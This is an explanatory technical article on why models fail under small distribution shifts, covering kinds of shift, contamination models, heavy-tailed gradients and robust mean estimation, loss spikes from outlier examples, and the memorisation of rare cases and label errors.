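# Why models trained on heavy-tailed, manipulated or mixed-source data fail under small distribution shifts, and how to measure their reliability

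## What a benign shift is and what it means for a model to be reliable

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. A model can do well on test data that resembles its training data and then make many more errors when the patients, customers or cameras change a little. The eye-disease classifier in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* recognised every image of diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, in its developers' internal data, but at first it recognised none of 457 such images from an outside collection. Nobody had tampered with the outside images, but they had a different colour cast and showed less advanced disease.

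Most failures are smaller. The radiology review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies that tested a model both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. In all six, the model performed worse on the outside data. One model's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% across hospitals. When developers applied another model to older trauma patients, it still flagged about 85% of those with the condition, but it correctly cleared only 70% of those without it, down from 94%.

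The new data only partly explains why a model fails after a small shift. Four faults in the training data can also make the model vulnerable: extreme values, rare or mislabelled cases, deliberate manipulation, and differences between data sources.

### What can change in a data distribution

A data distribution assigns a probability to every example that might turn up. Each example usually pairs an input X, such as a photograph or a row of patient records, with a label Y, the right answer, so the distribution is the joint probability P(X, Y). Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): developers search for the model f with the smallest average loss over their n training examples,

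(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction f(xᵢ) departs from the label yᵢ. The method rests on an assumption. If the training examples and the examples in use are independent draws from one distribution, then with enough data a low average loss in training means a low average loss in use. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, warn that ERM may fail severely once the distributions differ. They add that no model can generalise to data that bears no resemblance to its training data, so any claim of robustness has to name the shifts it covers.

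Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and test the model on it afterwards. Accuracy on this held-out part is in-distribution accuracy. Accuracy on data from a changed distribution is shifted accuracy, which many papers call out-of-distribution accuracy. The held-out part comes from the same hospitals, years and cameras as the rest of the data and shares their peculiarities, so a high score on it is weak evidence that the model will be accurate at other hospitals.

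The joint probability factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the standard names for shifts, which depend on which factor changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night: contrast and brightness change, but pedestrians keep the same label. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists evolving clinical conditions, newly collected versions of an existing dataset and new image styles among the usual causes of covariate shift.

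A label shift changes how common each answer is, P(Y), but not what the inputs for a given answer look like. In *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, about 21% of the developers' test images showed normal eyes, compared with 51% of the 68 cases in a clinic. A decision threshold that suits 21% normal eyes finds disease too often when 51% are normal, and the model's accuracy in the clinic was only 64.7%. The shift explains only part of this apparent failure, and a test score that was too high to begin with can also contribute. The first cause the developers list is a flaw in their own test, which allowed photographs of the same patient to be in both the training set and the test set. When they split the data by patient in a separate experiment, the model's average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from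 0.931 to 0.623.

In a concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so P(Y|X) changes even if P(X) does not. Suppose a bank's model predicts loan defaults from income, job and debts. If interest rates rise, the same household becomes more likely to default, but the table has no column for interest rates. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), missing variables make concept shift common in tables, whereas covariate shift is the main kind of shift in images because people label pictures consistently.

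Which repairs can work depends on the kind of shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares repairs on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them outside the assistant's scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, which is a label shift, the old system's precision (the share of its accepted answers that were right) fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting to the new proportions brought precision back to 0.935 but cut coverage, the share of requests the system handled, to 0.455. Results were worse under concept shift, which left P(X) unchanged and so could not be detected from the inputs alone. At a severity of 10%, the recalibrated system declined every request.

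A subpopulation shift changes how common each kind of case is without adding new kinds. In the benchmark *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), models predict the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awards. Cases with several applicants made up 36.1% of the data developers used to select their models and 45.8% of the later test cases. The share with six or more applicants rose from 10.9% to 19.3%. The share of cases with no award also rose, from 25.1% to 32.9%, which is a change in P(Y), so the categories of shift overlap in practice. *Change is Hard* (2023) extends the term to attributes that are absent from training and appear only in use, which is a harder problem because the model has no examples of them.

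### Benign shifts and adversarial inputs

A shift is benign when nobody designed it to cause errors. New users, a later year and a different mix of cases all count. An adversarial input, by contrast, is the work of someone who wants the model to fail. The attacker starts from an ordinary input x and searches for the small change ζ that raises the model's loss the most, within a size limit b:

maximise ℓ(f(x + ζ), y) subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ b.

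*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for such inputs with limits from 1/255 to 8/255. In the most common version of the attack, these limits let each colour value in an image change by at most one to eight of its 255 steps.

Adversarial and benign shifts call for different measurements. An attacker picks the worst input within reach, so the relevant measure is the loss on that input. A benign shift brings ordinary examples from new places or in new proportions, so the average loss over them is meaningful. The data alone may not show which kind of shift has happened. Zhou and colleagues' detector compares a batch of incoming inputs with clean ones, and they note that a benign shift can also trigger it, because the underlying test only checks whether two distributions are equal.

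A shift that is benign in this sense can still do severe harm, as the retinal model shows, although some authors use "benign" to mean harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, calls a shift benign if accuracy falls by less than about 4.84 percentage points. Four datasets with such shifts, among them hospital readmissions of diabetic patients and credit defaults, still set off every standard shift detector in the comparison. This happens because accuracy depends on how much of the data lands where the model makes mistakes, so data can move a long way within the region where the model is right without lowering accuracy. An alarm from a shift detector is therefore poor evidence of harm.

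### The path from clean data to data in use

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, set out how a model comes to face data unlike the data it learned from:

P₀ → (contamination) → P_train → (sampling) → P̂(N) → (shift) → P_test

P₀ is the clean distribution, which would generate the training examples if nothing went wrong. P_train is the contaminated distribution that actually generates them. P̂(N) is the finite sample of N examples that the developers hold, and P_test is the distribution of the data the model is used on. A model can do badly on P_test because P_train differs from P₀, because it has fitted quirks of the finite sample, or because P_test differs from P₀. Li and colleagues measure the shift from P₀ rather than from P_train. This separates errors in the dataset from changes in the world, and their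 training algorithm depends on that separation.

Each of the four faults in training data fits at one or more places on this path. Extreme values may be genuine draws from a heavy-tailed P₀, meaning one where they are far more common than under a normal distribution. The trouble then starts at the sampling step, where a few huge values can dominate an average. Extreme values produced by a broken instrument are contamination. Rare cases belong to P₀, but a finite sample holds only a handful of each, and a subpopulation shift can then make them common in P_test. Wrong labels are contamination, and so is poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. When data comes from many hospitals or phones, P₀ is a mixture of their distributions. The data in use may then weight the sources differently, or come from a source that contributed no training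 data.

The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of training examples that are wrong or that an adversary has replaced. Its exact meaning depends on what the adversary may do. The statistician Peter Huber proposed the classic model in 1964, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) states it as

P_train = (1 − ε) P₀ + ε H,

where H can be any distribution at all. Each training example comes from H with probability ε, so at ε = 0.01 a dataset of 10,000 has about 100 bad examples. The adversary chooses H without seeing the sample and can only add bad data.

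In the strong contamination model, unlike Huber's, the adversary inspects all N clean examples drawn from P₀ and then replaces any εN of them with anything. This power to remove examples matters most for rare cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patient records concern a rare disease. With ε = 0.01, a strong adversary can replace all 100, leaving the model no examples of the disease to learn from. Huber's adversary can only dilute them, from 1% of the data to 0.99% on average. Li and colleagues require ε to be below one half, since otherwise the bad examples could outnumber the good.

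The bad data need not be malicious in either model. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists mistakes by the people who curate a dataset alongside poisoning as causes of contamination. Researchers assume an adversary in order to prove guarantees, since a method that withstands the worst choice of bad examples also withstands the same number of accidental ones.

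*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that an adversary gains only a limited advantage from seeing the sample before corrupting it. If an algorithm works on n examples against an adversary who must commit to the corruption in advance, it can be made to work against one who looks first by collecting a larger dataset and running the algorithm on a random subsample. The theorem allows the larger dataset to grow as fast as the fourth power of n, which would be impractical for most projects, and certain tasks require at least some increase. The result compares adversaries with the same permitted changes, so it does not make Huber's adversary, who can only add examples, equivalent to one who can also delete them.

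### Confidence, calibration and the mix of cases

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the answer is right. A model is calibrated when these numbers agree with how often it is right: of the answers with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. To measure this, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, sort N predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps:

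expected calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

Both accuracy and calibration depend on the mix of cases in the test data. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on common cases and 60% accurate on rare ones. If 5% of cases are rare, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%. If 15% are rare, it is 0.85 × 98 + 0.15 × 60 = 92.3%. The error rate nearly doubles, from 3.9% to 7.7%, even though the model is no worse at either kind of case. Each extra percentage point of rare cases lowers accuracy by 0.38 points. The mix can differ this much between test sets. For CLINC, out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool in *Available Guardrails* and 18.18% of the official test data.

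Suppose the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.961. On held-out data with 5% rare cases, its calibration error is zero, because all the answers fall in one bin and 96.1% of them are right. At 15% rare cases, it overstates its accuracy by 3.8 points. A second version of the model gives 0.98 to common cases and 0.60 to rare ones, and it stays calibrated whatever the share of rare cases. Both versions have zero calibration error on the held-out data, so a developer cannot use that figure alone to predict which one will stay calibrated after the shift.

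### Five meanings of reliability

Researchers can mean different things by "reliable", and a model may be reliable in one sense but not in another. Which sense to use depends on the decision being made.

A company that will run a model on many cases, where every error costs about the same, mainly needs to forecast the total number of errors. For that purpose, a model is reliable if its average loss of accuracy, which is in-distribution accuracy minus shifted accuracy, is small. In the example, the loss is 3.8 points. The loss means little without the accuracy itself, because a model that is right on 60% of both common and rare cases loses nothing when the mix changes, but is no better than the model in the example at any mix.

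For a hospital deciding whether to use a model on all its patients, reliability means acceptable accuracy in the worst group, because the average can hide a group for whom the model barely works. In the example, worst-group accuracy is 60% at either mix. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tested Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% after Kumar rebalanced the training data, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. Measuring reliability this way requires someone to define the groups, and small groups give noisy estimates. If 5% of the cases in a 1,000-case test set are rare, a measured accuracy of 60% on those 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

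Developers who must choose between models often don't know which shift is coming, but they can compare the models' stability thresholds. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines the threshold as the smallest change to the data distribution, in inputs or proportions, that raises a model's error to a chosen limit. If the limit is 10% error, the model in the example reaches it when rare cases make up about 21% of the data. Another model, 97% accurate on common cases and 75% on rare ones, scores slightly lower on the held-out data (95.9% against 96.1%) but doesn't reach the limit until rare cases make up about 32%. This second model is the better choice for a developer who expects the mix to drift.

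A doctor can't decide what to do with one particular scan from these figures alone. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) calls a learner reliable only if it can attach a guarantee of correctness to a single prediction. This guarantee is stronger than high confidence, because even a calibrated model is wrong on about one in fifty of the predictions it makes with 0.98 confidence. The guarantee holds only under assumptions, typically that the true rule is among those the learner considers. A learner that never issues a guarantee meets the definition trivially, so the important measure is the share of cases the guarantees cover. Users can rely on these guarantees to decide whether to act on an output or pass the case to a person.

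For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, reliability can also mean consistent behaviour when someone repeats or rewords a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately from accuracy and exclude deliberate attacks. An agent that can cancel a subscription when a customer writes "cancel my subscription" should also do so when the customer writes "end my plan". Consistency matters when deciding whether to let an agent work unattended. Two agents might each succeed in half of all attempts, but one always completes the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. An operator can learn which tasks the first agent completes and automate those, but someone has to check every result from the second.

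## Outliers and heavy tails in the training data

Extreme values can distort training because it relies on averages. At each step, a training program takes a batch of B examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction in the model's parameters θ along which the loss on that example rises fastest. It then moves the parameters against the average gradient:

θ_new = θ − η × (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

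where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue from this that training a large model securely is unlikely to be easier than estimating a mean from partly corrupted data.

The tail index α measures how common extreme values are. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) uses a simple case for its simulations, in which a random value ξ satisfies

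P(|ξ| ≥ τ) = τ^(−α) for every τ ≥ 1.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. At α = 1.5, one value in a thousand exceeds 100. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and there is no finite mean when α is 1 or less.

### The sample mean and median-of-means

Suppose we average n independent values with standard deviation σ and want a bound on the error that fails with probability at most δ. For normal data, the error is at most about σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n). If we know only that the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality gives the weaker bound σ/√(nδ). With n = 1,000, σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.12 for normal data and 1.0 using Chebyshev's inequality.

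The weaker bound reflects large errors that can actually occur. For example, a quantity that is +1,000 or −1,000 once in a million draws and 0 otherwise, with both signs equally likely, has mean 0 and variance 1. A sample of 1,000 draws has about a one in a thousand chance of containing an extreme value, which would make the sample mean wrong by 1.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey estimators that do better. The simplest is median-of-means. Take the values 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 90:

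1. Split them into blocks without regard to their size: (2, 3, 1), (2, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 90).
2. Average each block, which gives 2, 3 and 31.
3. Take the median of these averages, which is 3.

The ordinary mean is 12, larger than eight of the nine values. The value 90 distorts the mean of only one block, and making it even larger would not change the median of the block means.

With k blocks of m values each, Chebyshev's inequality implies that each block average is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be off by more than this only if at least half the block averages are. On average, at most a quarter of them are, and the blocks are independent, so the chance that at least half are is at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 ln(1/δ), rounded up, keeps this chance at or below δ and gives an error of at most σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n) otherwise. In the example, this gives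 56 blocks and a bound of about 0.47.

This bound is about four times the one for normal data, but it grows just as slowly when the user requires more certainty. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises the sample mean's bound to 1,000 but the median-of-means bound only to 0.81. Lugosi and Mendelson also prove that no estimator can guarantee an error below σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with finite variance, so median-of-means is optimal up to a constant. The user has to choose δ in advance because it sets the number of blocks.

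No estimator fully makes up for infinite variance. If the data have finite moments only up to order 1.5, the best guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) when the variance is finite, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four times.

### Why corrupted points cost an error of order √ε

Corruption adds an error that more data cannot remove. If an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the sample, and the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction, this error is of order σ√ε.

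An example with two distributions shows why. In the first, every value is 0, and in the second, a value is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 0.1 and the variance is about 1. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can replace the tens with zeros. Nobody can then tell which distribution produced the sample, so any estimate of the mean is off by at least 0.05 for one of the two. If the adversary controls a fraction ε of the data, the rare value becomes 1/√ε with probability ε. The means then differ by ε × 1/√ε = √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles the error.

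The argument holds only if some genuine values are both rare and large. In normal data, the top 1% of values average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so deleting them all lowers the mean by only 0.027 standard deviations.

One corrupted point can move the ordinary sample mean any distance, so its error can be far larger than √ε. The robust algorithms that Li and colleagues build on achieve an error of order √ε in any number of dimensions, but they need a stable sample, in which removing any ε fraction of the points barely moves the mean. Heavy-tailed data may not be stable, so the analysis also treats up to an ε fraction of the clean points, those furthest from the mean, as outliers. This doesn't change the order of the error in the mean, but the discarded points may be the only examples of a kind of case that really occurs.

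### Outliers with opposing signals

Outliers can also influence which features a neural network learns. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used the whole training set at every step, which removed the randomness of sampling batches. They tracked the loss on every picture and identified the pictures whose loss had risen or fallen most in the latest step.

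Sorting these pictures by eye revealed pairs of groups that shared a strong feature but had different labels. In one pair, every picture had a bright blue sky, but only one group showed planes. A training step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on that group and raises it on the other by a similar amount, so the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. Language models showed the same pattern, for example between text where a colon is followed by "the" and text where it is followed by a new line.

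The sky matters early because an untrained network has no features for telling a bird from a plane but responds strongly to a large patch of blue. Guessing the class from the sky is the fastest way to lower the loss, so training amplifies that feature, and the loss becomes more sharply curved. With learning rate η, each step along a direction of curvature λ multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Once ηλ exceeds 2, the parameters overshoot by more each time. The network's predictions for sky pictures swing towards "plane" and back, and the losses on the two groups rise alternately until the overall loss spikes. Researchers call training near ηλ = 2 the edge of stability.

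The swings can be useful because the group with the higher loss has the larger gradient, which pushes the network to rely less on the sky. When Rosenfeld and Risteski used a very small learning rate, the swings disappeared and the opposing features kept growing. However, they did not formally define an outlier, and they conjectured the link to the edge of stability.

Later experiments support part of this account. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks. When it reached the edge of stability, they continued one copy unchanged and halved the learning rate of another. The unchanged copy learned outliers faster and typical examples more slowly than the other copy. The effect largely disappeared when they moved the outliers just as far from the typical examples but in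 random directions, so the outliers had to push the parameters the same way as well as be unusual. In the natural images, the correlation between an example's distance from the centre of its class and its alignment with the unstable direction was 0.39 at the edge of stability, compared with −0.11 earlier. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

The cause of loss spikes in large language models is more disputed. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces them to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that rounding errors drive one slow, irreversible kind. They also tested whether bad data causes a second, fast kind, using learning rates high enough to provoke spikes. Masking the 0.2% of tokens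 (words or pieces of words) with the highest losses removed the major spikes, but skipping the batches that set off a spike only delayed the next one. In one spike, the loss on a single token was 610, and replacing the word fragment before it with a comma cut the loss to 12.7. The same text is harmless at most points in training, so spikes depend on the model's state as well as the data.

Opposing outliers are a well-documented cause of spikes in small image networks, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the cause of spikes in large training runs as an open problem. A spike in a large run is therefore weak evidence of faulty data.

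### Heavy-tailed gradients in language data

Language data naturally has heavy tails because most ways of completing a sentence are rare. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the sizes of gradients on language data followed a power law of the form τ^(−α). They warn that a small sample from such a distribution can be very different from the whole.

Recent measurements have found heavy-tailed gradient noise, but not in every part of a model. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter language model on web text and found gradient noise consistent with a tail index of about 1.5. In *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Zhang and Lin (2026) measured the parts of a 287-million-parameter language model separately. The index was near 2, the value their method gives for normally distributed noise, in the attention layers, which combine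 information from different words. It was between 1.18 and 1.27 in one set of matrices in the layers that process each word separately. It was similarly low in an image network, at 1.12 to 1.25, so heavy tails are not limited to language models.

Larger batches average out much of the heavy tail that comes from the random choice of examples, but *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) points to a more persistent cause. Rare words together make up much of any text, and plain gradient descent learns them slowly even when it uses all the data at every step. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the problem with images by adding about 10,000 new classes of five pictures each to a set of handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which held half the data, while Adam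 learned both halves. Rosenfeld and Risteski likewise argue that strong opposing signals make gradients heavy-tailed across parameters without any randomness, in which case larger batches alone cannot fix the problem.

### From heavy tails to failure under a benign shift

A model can fail because a few examples determine which features it relies on. Suppose 90% of the training pictures with blue sky show planes. A network that labels every blue-sky picture a plane is right on 90% of them, in both the training and held-out data. In a new collection where only 60% of the blue-sky pictures show planes, its accuracy on them falls to 60%, a drop that could not be predicted from the held-out score.

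The evidence for this route is still indirect. Rosenfeld and Risteski showed that networks use the sky, but not how much accuracy they lose under a shift as a result. Kwag and colleagues tested networks on inputs more extreme than those in training. Staying at the edge of stability lowered the loss on these inputs when similar outliers had dominated training, but gave no benefit when examples near the boundary between classes had dominated. They call these results preliminary, and each comes from a single training run.

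Attempts to limit the influence of outliers can also cause failures, because real rare cases can look like errors. The usual method is clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. Suppose 1% of patients have a rare disease and each contributes a gradient of size 10 in the same direction, while the other gradients cancel out. The average gradient is 0.1. Clipping each patient's gradient at 2 reduces the average to 0.02, so the model learns about the disease from a signal one fifth as strong. The effect on held-out accuracy may be small while only 1% of patients have the disease, but it grows if the disease becomes common. Trimming, which deletes the extreme examples, removes the signal entirely. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses made the model learn less well overall, which suggests that many of those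 tokens were useful.

Clipping also protects poorly against actual errors, because a wrong label may not produce an unusually large gradient and many moderate errors can add up. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) inserted four stretches of random images and labels into the training of an image network, using an optimiser that can change its own update rule as it runs. Test accuracy fell by 50 and 66 percentage points in the first two stretches, about as much as with ordinary optimisers. The optimiser then added a rule to hold back batches with losses far above those of recent clean batches. Such a rule would also hold back a batch of genuine cases from an unfamiliar hospital.

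The third problem is that heavy-tailed losses make the average loss on a test set unstable. Suppose a language model has an average loss of 0.5 on 1,000 tokens, and one more token is added with a loss of 610, as in Chen and colleagues' example. The average rises to about 1.1. A developer comparing original and shifted test sets could mistake the effect of this one token for a general decline. Accuracy is much steadier, because one more error among 1,000 examples lowers it by only about 0.1 percentage points. But accuracy doesn't distinguish hesitant errors from confident ones, so it is worth reporting alongside a median-of-means estimate of the loss. A large gap between the median-of-means and the ordinary average means that a few examples account for much of the loss.

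### Checks to run

The first check is a tail plot, which shows the share of examples whose loss or gradient size exceeds each value τ, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α. For example, if 1% of losses exceed 5 and 0.1% exceed 23, the slope between those points is −ln 10 / ln(23/5), or about −1.5. A quantile-quantile plot is an alternative that compares the sorted values with those expected from a normal distribution. In *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), the quantile-quantile plots for a small language model rose above the diagonal line that normal noise would follow.

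The slope of a tail plot depends on few examples. In a test set of 10,000, only ten lie in the top 0.1%, so it is worth repeating the estimate on random resamples of the data and over different ranges of τ. Zhang and Lin use another estimator, which compares single values x with sums y of K values:

1/α̂ = (average of ln|y| − average of ln|x|) / ln K.

For independent normal values, a sum of K values is typically √K times as large as a single value, so the estimate is 2. With heavy tails, sums grow faster with K and the estimate falls. Correlation also lowers the estimate. If all the values in each sum are identical, the sum is K times a single value and the estimate is 1, even for perfectly normal data. Mixing values of different scales lowers it too. With K = 1,000 independent normal values in each sum, half of them a thousand times smaller than the rest, the estimate is about 1.05. Gradients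 from different parameters can be correlated and can differ greatly in scale, so some of the low estimates for neural networks may reflect correlation or mixed scales instead of heavy tails. Zhang and Lin present their own estimates only as descriptive. Shuffling the values before summing them reduces the effect of correlation, but not that of mixed scales.

A simpler figure is the share of the total loss that comes from the 1% of examples with the highest losses. If the losses follow an exact power law, this share is 0.01^(1 − 1/α), which is about 22% for α = 1.5 and 5% for α = 3. The share can also be high when the data are sound, because a classifier that is confidently right on 99% of examples will have nearly all its loss in the remaining 1%. It is therefore most informative when compared between datasets or stages of training.

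Statistics that outliers cannot distort are a safer way to flag them during training. In the list of nine numbers used earlier, 90 lies less than three standard deviations from the mean, because it inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. The median is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so 90 lies 88 times the median distance from the median. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training a large language model, uses a running median and the median distance from it to flag loss spikes. An alarm of this kind may come late. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that, during the training of a model with 375 billion parameters, the size of the gradient signaled a spike only in the last ten steps before it.

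The most direct way to check how outliers affect a model is to remove the most extreme 1% of training examples and retrain. Random variation between training runs can look like an effect, so the comparison needs several runs, plus control runs that remove a random 1% instead. If removing the extreme examples barely changes held-out accuracy but changes accuracy on shifted data, those examples shaped features that matter under the shift. If accuracy falls in a particular group, some of them were probably real cases that the model needs. If accuracy improves everywhere, the removed examples are more likely to be errors, though someone should still look at them before deleting them permanently.

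A developer who picks examples to remove by their final loss may miss influential ones, because the model may have fitted them by the end of training. Ranking examples by how much their loss jumps between steps, as Rosenfeld and Risteski did, can find these too. The developer should then remove both halves of an opposing pair, since removing only the birds photographed against the sky would strengthen the link between sky and planes.

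## Rare cases and memorised label errors

Some training examples are unusual because they come from a rare kind of case, and others because their labels are wrong. A neural network can fit either kind by memorising it, or learning the recorded label from that example alone. Memorising a rare case can make the model more accurate on similar cases, but memorising a wrong label can make it less accurate, especially after a shift.

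### The cost of not fitting rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. The earlier accuracy example had only two kinds of case, but here there are thousands, most of them rare. The learner isn't given their frequencies, and often cannot predict a subpopulation's label until it has trained on an example from it.

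In a sample of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. A learner that fails to fit such an example will probably be wrong on later cases from the same subpopulation too, so the failure costs as much accuracy as that subpopulation's share of the data. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + p₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong),

where

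p₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)]

and p is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to p(1 − p)^(n−1), so p₁ is the average frequency of those that do.

Suppose there are n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and p₁, the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen exactly once, is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these subpopulations is wrong 90% of the time. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to the 15% error that even the best learner cannot avoid.

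The added error is this large only when subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n make up a substantial share of the data. Much more common subpopulations rarely appear just once, and much rarer ones are unlikely to appear again.

Another of Feldman's cases shows that a learner can't memorise only the useful examples. In a sample of 10,000, half the data comes from 5,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and half from 50 million that each have a frequency of 1 in 100 million. About 1,840 subpopulations from the first group and 5,000 from the second will appear exactly once in the sample. With two possible labels, memorising the 1,840 examples from the first group raises accuracy by about 9 percentage points over guessing, while memorising the 5,000 from the second adds almost nothing. The learner can't tell the two groups apart because each of these examples is the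 only one from its subpopulation, so it has to memorise all 6,840 to gain the 9 points.

The same problem arises with wrong labels. A single photograph of an unfamiliar bird labelled "heron" may show a rare heron or a mislabelled crane, and the other photographs may not be enough to tell which. Feldman shows that fitting the label is still the best strategy if that label is more likely to be right than any other. Not fitting it increases the expected error in proportion to the gap between its probability of being right and that of the next most likely label. If "heron" is right with probability 0.8 and the next most likely label with probability 0.1, the increase is 70% of what it would be if "heron" were certain to be right. But when the dataset has many other photographs of the same species, the learner can infer the right label from those, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and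 may do harm.

The argument assumes that a model's answer on one example carries over to other examples from the same subpopulation. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers and considers it likely for neural networks.

### What neural networks memorise

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image networks. They used Feldman's memorisation score for a training example (xᵢ, yᵢ):

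mem(i) = P(a model trained on all the data predicts yᵢ) − P(a model trained without example i predicts yᵢ).

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. The influence of a training example on a test example is defined the same way, as the difference that including the training example makes to the probability of predicting the test example correctly.

Measuring these scores directly would mean retraining many times without each example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. Any given example is in about 70% of these training sets and missing from the rest, so the same models can be used to score every example. If 95% of the models trained on a picture predict its label, compared with 20% of the others, its score is 0.75.

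In an experiment with 2,000 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and labelling errors.

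The experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, give more direct support. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training picture raised the chance of a correct answer on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs, covering 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of the 888 depended on one training picture. Retraining without the training pictures in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test pictures, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. This matches the theory, in which each memorised example helps only with its own rare kind.

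Part of this benefit may disappear under a distribution shift. In the pairs with the strongest influence, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, and a new collection would not contain such matches. Most pairs had weaker influence and showed similar but separate scenes, so memorising those pictures is more likely to help with new data.

Limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy. Differentially private training restricts how much any single example can affect a model. In experiments Feldman cites, it reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Other experiments he cites found larger drops in accuracy for groups with less data.

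### Combining memorised features

Memorising examples can also help a model predict correctly when features appear in combinations that were absent from training. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) proves this for a linear model in which each example contains a few features, some of them very rare. If a test example combines t features that each appeared once in training, the extra squared error is at most about σ²t, up to a logarithmic factor, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Without noise, the model recovers most of the rare features exactly.

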